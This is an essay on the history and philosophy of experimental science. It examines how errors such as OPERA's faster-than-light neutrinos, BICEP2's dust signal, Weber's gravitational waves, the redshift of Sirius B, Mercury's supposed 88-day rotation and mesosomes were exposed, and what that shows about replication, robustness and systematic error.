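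Relativity does not allow neutrinos to travel faster than light, and earlier evidence also counted against the result. In 1987, neutrinos from a supernova reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had outrun light by the proportion OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years early. But the supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so the comparison was not conclusive. The OPERA team called its result an anomaly and kept checking.

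The measurement was difficult because CERN made the neutrinos in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds, 175 times as long as the effect, so nobody could tell when any one neutrino had left. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) therefore recorded the shape of each burst and calculated the time shift that best matched these shapes to the neutrinos' arrival times, using 15,223 neutrinos in the final version.

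Such a measurement contains statistical error, which comes from random variation between one neutrino and the next, and systematic error, which shifts every reading in the same direction. If each reading equals the true value plus a fixed error *b* plus random noise of typical size σ, then the average of *N* readings equals the true value plus *b*, give or take about σ/√*N*. Taking more readings reduces the random error in the average but does not change *b*. The scatter of the readings does not reveal *b* either, because adding the same amount to every reading does not change how far apart they are.

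OPERA's statistical error was 7.4 nanoseconds, and a hundred times as many neutrinos would have cut it to 0.74. But the largest fault in the apparatus made every neutrino seem 73 nanoseconds early, and more data would not have changed that. The mistake would just have looked like an effect of about 100 statistical standard deviations instead of 10.

Physicists include systematic errors in their total uncertainty, as OPERA did, but they can include only faults that they have thought of and whose size they have estimated. OPERA's fault was in a part of the timing system that the team had measured carefully. A receiver on the surface sent a time signal down 8.3 km of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. In 2006 and 2007 the team measured the delay along this path by two methods and got 40,996 nanoseconds both times, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond. That figure was correct at the time,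 but when the team measured the delay again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer.

| Measurement of the fibre path | Delay (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 |
| 2011, before reconnecting the fibre | 41,068.6 |
| 2011, after reconnecting the fibre | 40,994.1 |

By February 2012 the team had traced the difference to a fibre that was not plugged in properly. Less light reached the clock's receiver, so the electrical pulse there took longer to rise to the level that triggered the clock. The clock therefore ran late and recorded too early a time for each neutrino. Reconnecting the fibre restored the old delay, and loosening the connector reproduced the longer one.

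The team also found that the clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. The clock reset itself every 0.6 seconds, so this error grew to as much as 74 nanoseconds before each reset. It made neutrinos seem late, which partly offset the effect of the first fault. After the team corrected both faults, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8. This result is consistent with the speed of light.

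A test in 2011 did not show when the fibre had come loose, so the team turned to stored records of muons, particles that cosmic rays produce. Some muons cross the mountain almost horizontally and pass through OPERA and then LVD, another detector 160 metres further on. The time between the two signals should stay the same from year to year, but it jumped by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in about August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The fault had therefore been present for all the neutrino data, and the two detectors' records had contained evidence of it for three years.

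Repeating the experiment with the same clock did not reveal the fault. *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011) was among the papers that questioned OPERA's statistics. In late 2011, before anyone had found the fault, CERN sent much shorter bursts so that OPERA could time neutrinos one by one. This removed the statistical worry, but the neutrinos again seemed early because the timing signal still came through the same loose fibre. ICARUS, another detector under Gran Sasso, was a better check because it did not use OPERA's master clock. In March 2012, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that neutrinos from the same beam had not travelled faster than light.

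### BICEP2's signal from the sky

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, a process they call inflation. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which should have left a faint swirling pattern, known as B-modes, in the polarisation of the background. A number called *r* measures the strength of the waves and is zero if there were none.

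BICEP2, a small telescope at the South Pole with 512 detectors, observed about one per cent of the sky from 2010 to 2012. In March 2014 its team announced that it had found the pattern. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) put *r* at 0.20 and rejected *r* = 0 at 7.0 standard deviations.

The reading was correct, and the signal came from the sky. The team had tested the instrument by repeatedly splitting the data in two, making a map from each half and subtracting one map from the other. A signal from the sky should cancel out, while many instrumental faults would affect one half more than the other and leave a trace. These tests found no fault large enough to matter. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (Ade, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) reported that the team's next instrument, the Keck Array, detected the same pattern.

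But BICEP2's signal could have come from dust in our own galaxy instead of the early universe. Dust grains line up with the galaxy's magnetic field and give off polarised microwaves, which also contain B-modes. Astronomers can tell the two sources apart by how their brightness changes with frequency, but BICEP2 observed at only one frequency, 150 gigahertz. The Keck Array had confirmed the signal, but it looked at the same patch of sky at the same frequency, so it would have seen the same dust.

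No public map of polarised dust existed in early 2014, so the team used five models, which predicted between a tenth and a fifth of the power that the telescope had measured. Most assumed that about 5 per cent of the dust's emission was polarised. Power rises with the square of that share, so a share of about 13 per cent would have explained the whole signal. The team acknowledged in its paper that existing data could not rule this out.

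The team's only direct evidence against dust came from comparing its map with an older one at 100 gigahertz, and it amounted to 1.7 standard deviations. When the team simulated a sky in which dust caused the whole excess, 45 of 500 trials gave stronger evidence against dust than the real data did. The figure of 7.0 standard deviations measured how strongly the data ruled out noise or a known distortion of the background by galaxies as the source of the pattern. It assumed that dust contributed nothing, so taking it as the confidence in gravitational waves would have been a serious mistake.

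Before a journal published the paper in June, the team added a note about new results from Planck, a European satellite. These showed that the polarised share could reach 20 per cent and tended to be higher in areas with less dust, such as the patch the team had chosen because it contained so little.

The two groups then combined their data. Planck had observed at 353 gigahertz, where polarised dust is about 25 times brighter, relative to the background, than at 150 gigahertz. Planck's map of this patch was too noisy to settle the matter alone, but any pattern that appeared in both maps and was much brighter at 353 had to be mostly dust. Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015), in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*, detected dust at 5.1 standard deviations. Their best estimate of *r* fell to about 0.05, with an upper limit of 0.12. Even if *r* were zero, noise would produce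 evidence for gravitational waves at least this strong 8 per cent of the time. Adding data at 95 gigahertz helped to lower the limit to 0.07 (*BICEP2 / Keck Array VI*, 2015). BICEP2 had not detected gravitational waves from inflation, though inflation may still have produced them.

### The experimenter's regress

OPERA's team found the fault in its own experiment, and BICEP2's team co-wrote the paper that undid its claim. Weber never gave up his claim, and the sociologist Harry Collins, who began following the field in 1972, thought that the experiments alone could not have forced him to.

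Collins's reason was the experimenter's regress. A laboratory that builds a bar like Weber's and detects nothing may simply have a poor bar, and the obvious way to test it is to see whether it detects the disputed waves. Following the original design closely does not solve the problem, because experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down. According to *Annotated bibliography* (2023), Collins thought the regress was common in frontier science. The idea is still current, and *Scientific Promise* (2026) calls it "a vicious circularity of justification".

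Weber did argue this way. He replied to Garwin that the IBM bar had a tenth of the mass of his own smallest working detectors and lacked proper temperature control, so its failure to detect anything meant little. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, maintains that negative results alone did not discredit Weber's claims. Certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. Garwin was determined. Inside Science recounts that before his talk at a June 1974 meeting, with Weber and Douglass in the front row, he offered to sit down if either man would stand up and admit the error. Neither did, so Garwin gave the talk.

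Franklin's reply relied mainly on the artificial pulses that the critics could detect and Weber's method of analysis missed. He added that the critics had exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. Weber's method could count a single large jolt several times, which Weber thought made real waves easier to find. Levine answered that this would multiply the noise in the same way. Weber also suggested that his bars might store energy that a weak wave could release, making them more sensitive than calculated. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this by feeding pulses too weak to register into its own detector. None became detectable in two months.

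Peter Kafka and his colleagues in Munich and Frascati built detectors as similar to Weber's as they could. In 1974 Weber counted their results as support because they had seen a significant number of coincidences. Their final analysis, in 1978, used both the critics' method and a close approximation to Weber's, and found no sign of gravitational waves with either.

Collins answered that Weber could have held out longer. He points out on Cardiff University's website that Weber could have refused to accept the artificial pulses as a test, since they pushed the bar with an electric force rather than gravity. Some physicists had calibrated bars using the gravity of nearby moving masses, but Weber could have rejected that too, because a wave from deep space might act differently.

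Franklin's reply holds for Weber's evidence. The programming error, the four-hour gap between the records and the excess confined to one time bin were all faults that people could recognise without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, so the circularity did not arise. Likewise, the OPERA team could measure the delay in a fibre without knowing how fast neutrinos travel.

The reply is weaker as proof that there were no waves of the strength Weber claimed, because in 1975 physicists relied on theory alone to conclude that a real wave would act on a bar much as a test pulse did. Franklin himself says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the case is not typical of physics, and his reason concerns these stand-in signals. Collins is therefore right that a determined person could have kept the dispute open, but that does not mean the two sides had equally good reasons, since Weber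 needed a new assumption for each test that went against him.

Franklin and Collins later wrote a chapter together, reaching a new agreement and setting out their remaining differences. More historical research may not settle all of these differences. In *Pluralism in Historiography*, Kinzel uses their rival accounts of Weber to argue that historians select and interpret events according to their aims, and that neutral standards cannot always decide between the resulting accounts.

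Later gravitational-wave teams routinely used known-answer tests. At LIGO, a pair of American observatories that measure tiny changes in the length of 4 km arms, a few people twice secretly inserted a false signal to see how the rest would interpret it. Collins watched both exercises and noted that the analysts still had to agree on assumptions they could not prove. Then, on 14 September 2015, LIGO recorded a real wave. Collins heard of it within hours, at first thought it was another false alarm, and was convinced by that Thursday. He writes that physicists can now judge a detector by whether it gets the right result, which was impossible in Weber's time. They also have a better idea of how sensitive Weber's detector needed to be. According to *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves*, detecting even a supernova in our own galaxy would require a detector about a million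 times as sensitive as his.

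## Can a correct theory or many agreeing observers hide a wrong reading?

Physicists can now judge a gravitational-wave detector partly by whether it finds the signals that theory predicts. But a faulty measurement can also give the expected result. In 1925 an astronomer seemed to confirm Arthur Eddington's prediction from general relativity. The theory was correct, but the prediction and the measurement were both too small by a factor of four. Many observers can also agree on a wrong reading. Astronomers accepted the wrong period for Mercury's rotation for 75 years, and microbiologists spent about 20 years studying a bacterial structure that their own chemicals had produced.

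### The redshift of Sirius B

Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, has a faint companion, Sirius B. It is a white dwarf, the dense core that remains when a star has used up its fuel, and it packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball slightly smaller than the Earth. General relativity predicts that light loses energy as it climbs out of a star's gravity, which shifts the lines in its spectrum towards the red. Astronomers express this shift as a speed, because a star moving away from us at that speed would shift its lines by the same amount. For a star of mass M and radius R, the speed is

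v = GM/(Rc)

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For the Sun, v is 0.636 km/s. To get the figure for another star, multiply 0.636 by its mass and divide by its radius, both in solar units.

In 1924 Eddington wrote to Walter Adams, at Mount Wilson Observatory in California, to ask whether he could measure the shift. *The gravitational redshift of Sirius B* (Joyce, Barstow and colleagues, 2018) reports that Eddington estimated it at 28.5 km/s in his letter and that Adams published a value of 23 km/s in 1925. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics* (Peebles, 2016) gives Adams's measurement as 21 km/s and says he cited a prediction of 20 km/s from Eddington. *Tests of General Relativity* (2017) notes that Adams stated no uncertainty. In 1928 J. H. Moore also measured 21 km/s, using a different kind of telescope at another observatory.

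The formula was right, but Eddington put the wrong radius into it.

| Values used | Mass (Sun = 1) | Radius (Sun = 1) | 0.636 × mass ÷ radius (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 0.85 | 0.027 | 20 |
| Modern | 1.02 | 0.0081 | 80 |

Correcting the mass raises the prediction by a factor of only 1.2, while correcting the radius raises it by a factor of 3.3. Nobody could measure the radius directly, so Eddington calculated it from the star's brightness and temperature. He assumed the surface was about 8,000 degrees, but it is nearer 25,000. A hotter surface gives off more light per square metre, so a star of that brightness must have a much smaller radius than he calculated.

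The measurement was too low for a different reason, which was that light from Sirius A, nearly 10,000 times as bright as its companion, scattered into Adams's spectra. Einstein Online's *Gravitational redshift and White Dwarf stars* says that about half the light he studied came from Sirius A, whose own gravitational redshift is less than 1 km/s. If the measured position of a line were a simple average of the two stars' lines, an equal mixture would give about 40 km/s, and a reading of 20 km/s would require three parts Sirius A to one part Sirius B. But Sirius A's lines are narrower and so easier to measure in a blend. Adams and Moore also relied on lines of metals such as magnesium. Jesse Greenstein, J. B. Oke and Harry Shipman re-examined the matter in 1971 and said that such lines do not occur in white dwarfs, so these must have come from Sirius A.

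Moore's measurement therefore gave less support than it seemed to. Both telescopes were pointed at a faint star beside the same very bright one, although Peebles notes that astronomers might have expected Moore's refractor and Adams's reflector to scatter light differently. The scattered light may also have affected the prediction, since astronomers judged the temperature of Sirius B from its spectrum.

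The historian Norriss Hetherington argued in 1980 that Adams's expectations had influenced his result of about 20 km/s, and Greenstein, Oke and Shipman disputed this in 1985. Scattered light explains why the measured value was too low, but not why it was so close to Eddington's prediction. The closeness could be a coincidence, or the prediction could have swayed Adams, without his noticing, in many small decisions about which lines on a poor photographic plate to trust. The letter that Joyce and colleagues describe is slight evidence against such influence, because it mentioned 28.5 km/s, well above Adams's result. Moore's agreement is harder to treat as a coincidence, because he knew both Adams's result and the prediction.

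There is better evidence that expectation affected how the result was received. According to Einstein Online, everyone liked Adams's result, and decades passed before anyone complained about the scattered light. Also, nobody could repeat the measurement from 1930 to 1950, because the two stars appeared too close together. In 1956 Robert Trumpler, who had spent more than 30 years measuring the speeds of stars, listed an observed value of 19 and a predicted value of 20 without questioning either. Peebles calls this a caution about the hazards of empirical science rather than a criticism of Trumpler. The same list gave an observed value of 21 and a predicted value of 17 for another white dwarf, 40 Eridani B. Those figures have held up well, but a reader could not have told from the two comparisons alone which one was wrong.

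By 1971 Sirius B had moved further from Sirius A. Greenstein, Oke and Shipman measured 89 km/s, give or take 16, and calculated a new prediction of 83 km/s.

More precise measurements with the Hubble Space Telescope in 2013 implied a mass for Sirius B about 10 per cent different from the one astronomers had calculated from the two stars' orbit. Joyce and colleagues suspected the instrument, so in 2018 they used it to observe both stars within about half an hour and compared the same hydrogen line in each. A fault that shifted both lines equally would cancel out. In one of their two sets of spectra, the lines were 1.71 ångströms apart, which corresponds to 78.1 km/s. Adding 3.2 km/s for the difference in the stars' orbital speeds and subtracting 0.8 km/s for the redshift of Sirius A gives 80.5 km/s. Their final value was 80.65 ± 0.77 km/s, which gave a mass that agreed with the orbit. They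 had looked for a fault because their result disagreed with expectation, a reason Adams didn't have, but comparing Sirius B with Sirius A would have been a good check whatever the result.

### Mercury's 88-day rotation

Giovanni Schiaparelli, who had drawn the first network of canals on Mars, turned to Mercury in 1881. Mercury never appears far from the Sun, so at twilight it is low in the sky, where the air blurs it badly. Schiaparelli instead observed it high up in full daylight. Astronomy's *The strange history of Mercury's spots* (2022) describes how, on 6 February 1882, he saw a group of dark spots shaped like a figure 5. He thought he saw the 5 again in May and September, when Mercury was once more east of the Sun. When it was west of the Sun, he kept seeing a different dark patch.

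Observers saw the same markings whenever Mercury returned to the same side of the Sun. This suggested that it always kept one face towards the Sun, as the Moon does towards the Earth, and so rotated once in each 88-day orbit. Schiaparelli made 150 drawings over seven years and announced this result in late 1889. Several French and American astronomers confirmed it, as did Eugène Antoniadi in the 1920s, using the telescope at Meudon with which he had resolved the canals of Mars into irregular detail.

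Theory also gave a good reason to believe it. The Sun's gravity raises a tidal bulge on Mercury, and its pull on the bulge should have slowed the planet until its rotation matched its orbit. In 1966 Physics Today's *The rotation of Mercury* called the 88-day period an "aesthetically satisfying belief" and said that almanacs and reference books had long printed it.

By then radar had shown it was wrong. In 1965 Gordon Pettengill and Rolf Dyce bounced radio waves off Mercury, a method that did not require anyone to recognise a marking. As a planet turns, one edge moves towards us and the other away, which spreads the echo over a range of frequencies, and a faster rotation spreads it more. They found a rotation period of 59 days, give or take 5.

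Giuseppe Colombo soon suggested that Mercury's rotation period was exactly two-thirds of its orbital period, or 58.646 days, so the planet rotates three times every two orbits. *The Rotation of the Planet Mercury* (1965) explains this by the Sun's pull on the tidal bulge and on a permanent irregularity in the planet's shape. Earlier theorists correctly expected the Sun to lock Mercury's rotation to its orbit, but they considered only one kind of lock.

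#### Why the same face kept coming back

Mercury and the Earth return to the same positions relative to the Sun about every 116 days. Observers in the northern hemisphere get their best evening views in spring, at about every third return, or 348 days apart. Mercury turns once every 58.646 days, so it makes 5.93 turns in that time. After allowing for the Earth's slightly different position, an observer sees the planet turned by only about 9 degrees since the last good view. Someone who looked mainly in the best season would therefore see almost the same face every year, just as if Mercury rotated once every 88 days.

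In *Mercury's Rotation Period*, Smith and Reese (1968) calculated the view for all 82 of Mercury's greatest separations from the Sun in a 13-year cycle. They found that northern observers who used only the favourable ones would see essentially the same regions for as long as seven years running. Observers in the southern hemisphere would have seen the longitudes change quickly from year to year, and Smith and Reese thought that Schiaparelli or Antoniadi might have found the true period much earlier from Africa, Australia or South America. They also noted that when Mercury is nearest the Sun, it moves about 6.35 degrees a day around its orbit while rotating 6.14 degrees. The line between day and night then stays almost still on its surface for about 20 days, so a spot near that line seems not to move.

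These effects cannot fully explain Schiaparelli's mistake, because he also observed at other times of year. Astronomy compared his drawings with simulated views of the planet and found a 5 in the simulation for February 1882. When he saw it again in May, he was looking at nearly the opposite side of Mercury, and the simulation for that day hardly resembles a 5. He seems to have learned from the first sighting what to look for. He noticed that his spots moved more than they should, and attributed some of this to a wobble that an uneven orbit would cause and the rest to an atmosphere with bright clouds.

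The markings were faint enough to allow this. Smith and Reese measured an unusually conspicuous one and found that it contrasted with its surroundings by 20 per cent on the planet but only 8 per cent when seen through the daytime sky. Most others had less than half that contrast. They also found that the position of one prominent feature, which appears in 8 of Antoniadi's 20 drawings, varied over 75 degrees of longitude, so at least some of the drawings had to be badly wrong.

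After the radar result, other researchers used the old drawings to derive a period of 58.4 days, with a stated error of 0.4 days. Smith and Reese agreed with the answer but objected to the method, because the result depended heavily on four pairs of Antoniadi's drawings, and they found other drawings of his that seriously conflicted with three of the pairs. Researchers had now used Antoniadi's drawings to support both 88 days and 59. French astronomers also found that the photographs and sketches from the Pic du Midi observatory, which had once helped to confirm 88 days, fitted either period.

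Before 1968, everyone who used markings to find Mercury's rotation period had inferred it from the markings' reappearance, and nobody had measured them moving. Smith and Reese took 96 usable photographs in two and a half years, and some from the spring of 1968 showed spots crossing the disc over several days. That motion gave a period of 61.1 ± 1.7 days, enough to rule out 88 days. By comparing photographs taken many rotations apart, including one from 1942, they improved this to 58.663 ± 0.021 days. They already knew the radar result, but the daily motion was a new kind of evidence, and the timing of the best viewing seasons could not have produced it.

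### Mesosomes, a structure made by the fixative

Bacteria are so small that a light microscope shows little inside them. An electron microscope shows far more, but the specimen must be in a vacuum and thin enough for the beam to pass through. In the 1950s microbiologists learned to preserve, or fix, bacteria with osmium tetroxide, embed them in resin and cut them into extremely thin slices. Many slices contained a folded, bag-like membrane that seemed to grow inwards from the cell membrane. George Chapman and James Hillier described these structures in 1953, and Philip Fitz-James called them mesosomes in 1960.

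Many laboratories saw mesosomes, and researchers soon assigned them a function. In 1963 François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, which pulls the two copies apart as it grows, before the cell divides. In *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium, mesosomes seemed to touch the DNA. Antoinette Ryter used series of slices to build a model in which the mesosome splits in two and separates the copies. Nanne Nanninga, who worked in an Amsterdam electron microscopy laboratory, recounts this in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023). In *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a colleague recalls that the head of the laboratory, Woutera van Iterson, saw the images as confirmation of Jacob's model.

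Around 1967 Nanninga began to use freeze-fracturing, in which the experimenter freezes bacteria, breaks them open in a vacuum and makes a metal replica of the broken surface. This needs no fixative. At first the new technique seemed to support the old one, and his paper *Structural Features of Mesosomes* (1968) described the surface of mesosomes in detail. But he later found that mesosomes appeared in cells he had fixed with osmium before freezing and not in cells frozen without fixation.

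This was close to an ideal intervention. The cells he fixed before freezing also served as a known-answer test, because they showed that freeze-fracturing could reveal mesosomes when they were present. It was therefore hard to blame the technique for their absence from the unfixed cells. There was also reason to trust the unfixed images more, because fixation kills cells, while freezing can preserve them alive, as other researchers had found when frozen yeast started growing again after it thawed.

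Nanninga recalls that his talks on the result met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. In 1971 he wrote only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed material, which he says understated his real opinion. The evidence was more complicated than his account suggests. Glycerol, which microscopists add to protect cells from ice, greatly increased the number of mesosomes in unfixed cells, so a researcher who switched from fixing to freezing could replace one cause of the artefact with another.

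In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues avoided fixation and staining by cutting thin slices from frozen cells. They used glucose to limit damage from freezing. Cutting damaged the slices badly, but always in the direction of the knife, so they could recognise its marks. They confirmed that mesosomes were artefacts that appeared in large numbers during osmium fixation.

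The images could still carry information about something else. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* (2022) reported similar structures in many bacteria treated with a toxic compound, but the structures were not conspicuous in untreated bacteria. The paper accepts that fixatives cause mesosomes and interprets the difference as a sign of damaged membranes.

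#### What settled the question?

The case interests philosophers because it seems to test Ian Hacking's argument from coincidence. They call a result robust when several methods with little in common produce it.

*Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994) summarises Nicolas Rasmussen's 1993 argument that robustness had failed. By his account, microscopists treated images from various preparation techniques as support for mesosomes for 15 years before deciding that the techniques had created the mesosomes. He thought the microscopists had not used robustness to choose between conflicting observations. He also compared the case with Joseph Weber's gravitational waves, because in both cases researchers seemed to judge each technique by whether it gave the result they believed.

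Sylvia Culp replied that Rasmussen had not read enough of the research. According to *Defending Robustness*, the more robust body of data eventually counted against mesosomes, and microscopists relied on robustness in their reasoning and were justified in doing so.

Robert Hudson disagreed with both of them. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he argued that microbiologists had used what he called reliable process reasoning. They asked whether they had grounds to trust the process that produced an image, and stopped trusting fixation when experiments showed what it did to membranes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, Hudson held that scientists who relied on robustness would never have believed in mesosomes. Marcel Weber, another philosopher, thought the researchers had used no special kind of reasoning. In his view, they had shown that the fixative caused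 the mesosomes in the same way that experimenters show any cause and effect.

Rasmussen later extended his argument, saying that the microbiologists' methods kept changing and that the same is true of all experimental work. Hudson replied in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003).

Culp's account is hard to apply in practice. For years some techniques showed mesosomes and others did not, so a microscopist who followed her advice would have had to decide which evidence was more robust. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody has offered a way to measure robustness. Counting the techniques on each side would not help if several of them used osmium, just as the laboratories that repeated the polywater recipe had all used freshly drawn glass.

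Hudson and Marcel Weber seem closer to the truth about what decided the matter. Nanninga changed one step and found that mesosomes came and went with it, so no one had to weigh one set of techniques against another. But such a comparison still needs a second technique that can show what happens without the first. *Seeing Things*, a review of Hudson's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, questions whether his principle competes with robustness, and here the two do overlap. Dubochet's frozen slices made Nanninga's conclusion more secure because they differed from Nanninga's replicas in so many ways.

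Mesosomes also failed a test that other cell structures pass. Nobody ever isolated one by breaking cells open and spinning the contents in a centrifuge, though biologists can recover nuclei and mitochondria this way more or less intact, sometimes with their enzymes still working.

### How often do stated errors miss the truth?

Famous failures cannot show how common such mistakes are. The constants of physics give a better idea, because scientists have measured them repeatedly, stated an error range each time, and later obtained far more precise values. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared the earlier ranges with the later values in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986). If errors follow the usual bell curve and scientists judge them well, a range of one standard deviation either side should miss the true value about one time in three, and a range of two about one time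 in twenty. They found that the stated ranges missed the later values considerably more often than that. Scientists have to use judgement to estimate systematic error, and they tended to underestimate it.

The speed of light is the best-known example. The American physicist Raymond Birge, who reviewed measurements of many constants and published recommended values, gave it as 299,796 km/s in 1929 and 299,776 in 1941. Each value had a probable error of 4, meaning that the true value should lie within 4 km/s of it half the time. Several measurements in the 1930s had agreed on a value close to 299,775, and Birge wrote in 1941 that the figure had at last settled down. After the war, Louis Essen in Britain measured the speed with microwaves in a metal cavity and got about 299,792. The correct figure is 299,792.458, so Birge's 1941 value was much less accurate than his 1929 value. It missed by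 more than four probable errors, which should happen less than once in a hundred tries.

The physicist Richard Feynman told a similar story about the charge of the electron in a 1974 graduation speech at the California Institute of Technology. Robert Millikan had measured the charge by watching electrified oil drops fall and rise in air, but his value was slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the air's viscosity. Feynman said that each later result was a little higher than the one before. He explained that physicists looked hard for a mistake when their value was far above Millikan's, and less hard when it was closer to his.

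The published values look different. They are in units of 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, in which the modern value is 4.8032.

| Year | Published by | Value and stated error | Distance from the modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | 4.774 ± 0.005 | 5.8 |
| 1929 | Birge | 4.770 ± 0.005 | 6.6 |
| 1941 | Birge | 4.8025 ± 0.0010 | 0.7 |

The accepted value first moved slightly in the wrong direction, then jumped almost all the way to the modern one because of a different method. In 1928 Erik Bäcklin in Sweden used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, which gives the number of atoms in a known mass and, from that, the charge on each electron. He got about 4.79, and by the mid-1930s X-ray measurements gave about 4.80. None of them depended on the viscosity of air. In Millikan's method, the charge varies as the viscosity to the power of 1.5, so a viscosity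 only 0.4 per cent too low was enough to make his charge 0.6 per cent too low. Physicists measured the viscosity again in the 1930s and found that his figure was too low. Correcting it brought the oil-drop results into line with the X-ray ones.

The gradual climb Feynman described therefore does not appear in the main published values. His explanation may still be partly right. Birge kept a value close to Millikan's in 1929, after Bäcklin had published, and some physicists at first suspected that the crystals or the X-ray method were at fault. We also can't tell from published values how many results physicists rechecked or threw away for being too far from Millikan's.

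## Which exposed the errors: theory, intervention or replication?

X-ray measurements showed that Millikan's value for the electron's charge was wrong before physicists traced the fault to the viscosity of air. The comparison below covers eleven other errors that came to light in different ways, with times counted from the original claim.

| Claim | First strong evidence of error | Explanation of the artefact | What ended belief | Time to evidence | Time to end of belief |
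|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals of Mars, 1877 | Greenwich classroom tests, 1903 | The eye joins unresolved detail into lines (proposed 1894) | Mariner 4, 1965 | 26 years | 88 years |
| Mercury's 88-day rotation, 1889 | Radar, 1965 | Timing of the best views, and expectation | The same radar result | 76 years | 76 years |
| N-rays, 1903 | Salvioni's blank test, 1904 | How the eye responds to dim light (proposed 1903) | Several tests and growing disbelief, 1904–06 | 1 year | 3 years |
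| Millikan's electron charge, 1917 | X-ray measurements, from 1928 | Wrong viscosity for air | Agreement between X-ray and corrected oil-drop values, by 1941 | 11 years | up to 24 years |
| El Azizia temperature, 1922 | Original log sheet, 2011 | Misread thermometer (probable) | Committee's verdict, 2012 | 89 years | 90 years |
| Redshift of Sirius B, 1925 | New measurement, 1971 | Scattered light from Sirius A | The same measurement | 46 years | 46 years |
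| Mesosomes, 1953 | Frozen cells with and without fixative, about 1970 | The fixative made them | Further work on frozen cells, by 1983 | about 17 years | up to 30 years |
| Polywater, 1962 | Chemical analyses, 1968 and 1970 | Impurities | Heavy-water test and more analyses, by 1973 | 6 years | 11 years |
| Weber's gravitational waves, 1969 | Program error and other faults, 1973 | Only partly explained | Negative results from calibrated detectors, by 1975 | 4 years | 6 years |
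| OPERA's early neutrinos, 2011 | New measurement of the fibre delay, 2011 | Loose optical fibre | Repair of the fibre, and ICARUS, 2012 | 3 months | 6 months |
| BICEP2's primordial signal, 2014 | Planck's dust data, 2014 | Dust in our galaxy | Joint analysis, 2015 | a few months | about 1 year |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement, especially for N-rays and mesosomes, which lost support gradually.

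### Theory was on both sides

Four of the readings conflicted with what scientists already believed about the things being measured. The sea should have kept El Azizia cooler, polywater should have turned the oceans into polywater long ago, Weber's waves would have required far too much energy, and OPERA's neutrinos would have violated relativity. These objections made people suspicious, but none ended belief without further evidence.

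In four other cases, theory supported the error. Tides were expected to have locked one side of Mercury toward the Sun, Adams's redshift matched Eddington's prediction, mesosomes fit a model of how bacteria divide their DNA, and many cosmologists expected gravitational waves from inflation. Belief lasted a median of 38 years in these four cases and about 8 years in the four where theory opposed the error. With so few cases, and a range from months to decades in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

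A theory of the instrument was more useful, because people could use it to choose which test to run. The heavy-water test worked because chemists knew how far deuterium should shift an infrared band. Astronomers could identify dust in the Planck satellite's data because they knew how the brightness of dust changes with frequency.

### Why failed replications led to stalemate

When other people could not repeat a result, its supporters could still defend it. Blondlot blamed insensitive eyes, Lowell blamed turbulent air, and Weber blamed small detectors. In 1661 Robert Boyle advised people who could not repeat an experiment to suspend judgement rather than accept the report or call its author a liar. The philosopher Joseph Agassi recounts this in Zetetic Scholar (1980), a journal about claims of the paranormal. Boyle doubted a report of white gold from Madagascar, which Agassi thinks was platinum.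 Boyle's advice is sensible, but it does not settle whether a result is real.

An intervention or a new kind of instrument settled seven of the eleven cases. The interventions were Nanninga's comparison of fixed and unfixed cells, the heavy-water test and the repair of OPERA's fibre. The new instruments were the Mars spacecraft, radar, X-rays and Planck. Using a new instrument that is unlikely to share the old one's faults is also a form of independent replication, so replication did help expose the errors, although repeating the same method achieved little.

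Some of the most effective tests used the proponents' own evidence, as Wood's did in Nancy and Rousseau's did with heavy water, so nobody could blame the result on the critic's eyes or samples.

Four cases do not fit the pattern:

- **El Azizia.** Nobody could repeat the reading or interfere with it. An old log sheet gave the error away.
- **Sirius B.** Astronomers used much the same method as before, once the star had moved away from its bright neighbour.
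- **N-rays.** Support was already falling before Wood's letter appeared, for several reasons.
- **Weber's waves.** Failed replications did most of the work. They carried weight because the critics had shown, with test pulses, that their detectors could respond.

Strong evidence from an intervention did not always change minds either. Sixty-two years passed between the Greenwich experiments and Mariner 4.

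### How much is agreement worth?

Several laboratories made polywater, and their agreement made the error more convincing. A calculation shows how little evidence agreement can provide when laboratories may share a fault.

Suppose that 10 per cent of claims of some kind are real. A laboratory that looks for a real effect finds it 90 per cent of the time. Where there is no effect, it reports one by accident 5 per cent of the time. But in 10 per cent of the cases where there is no effect, all the laboratories share an artefact, such as contaminated glass, and each then gets a positive result 90 per cent of the time. If *n* laboratories all report the effect, the probability that it is real is

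0.1 × 0.9ⁿ / [0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ)]

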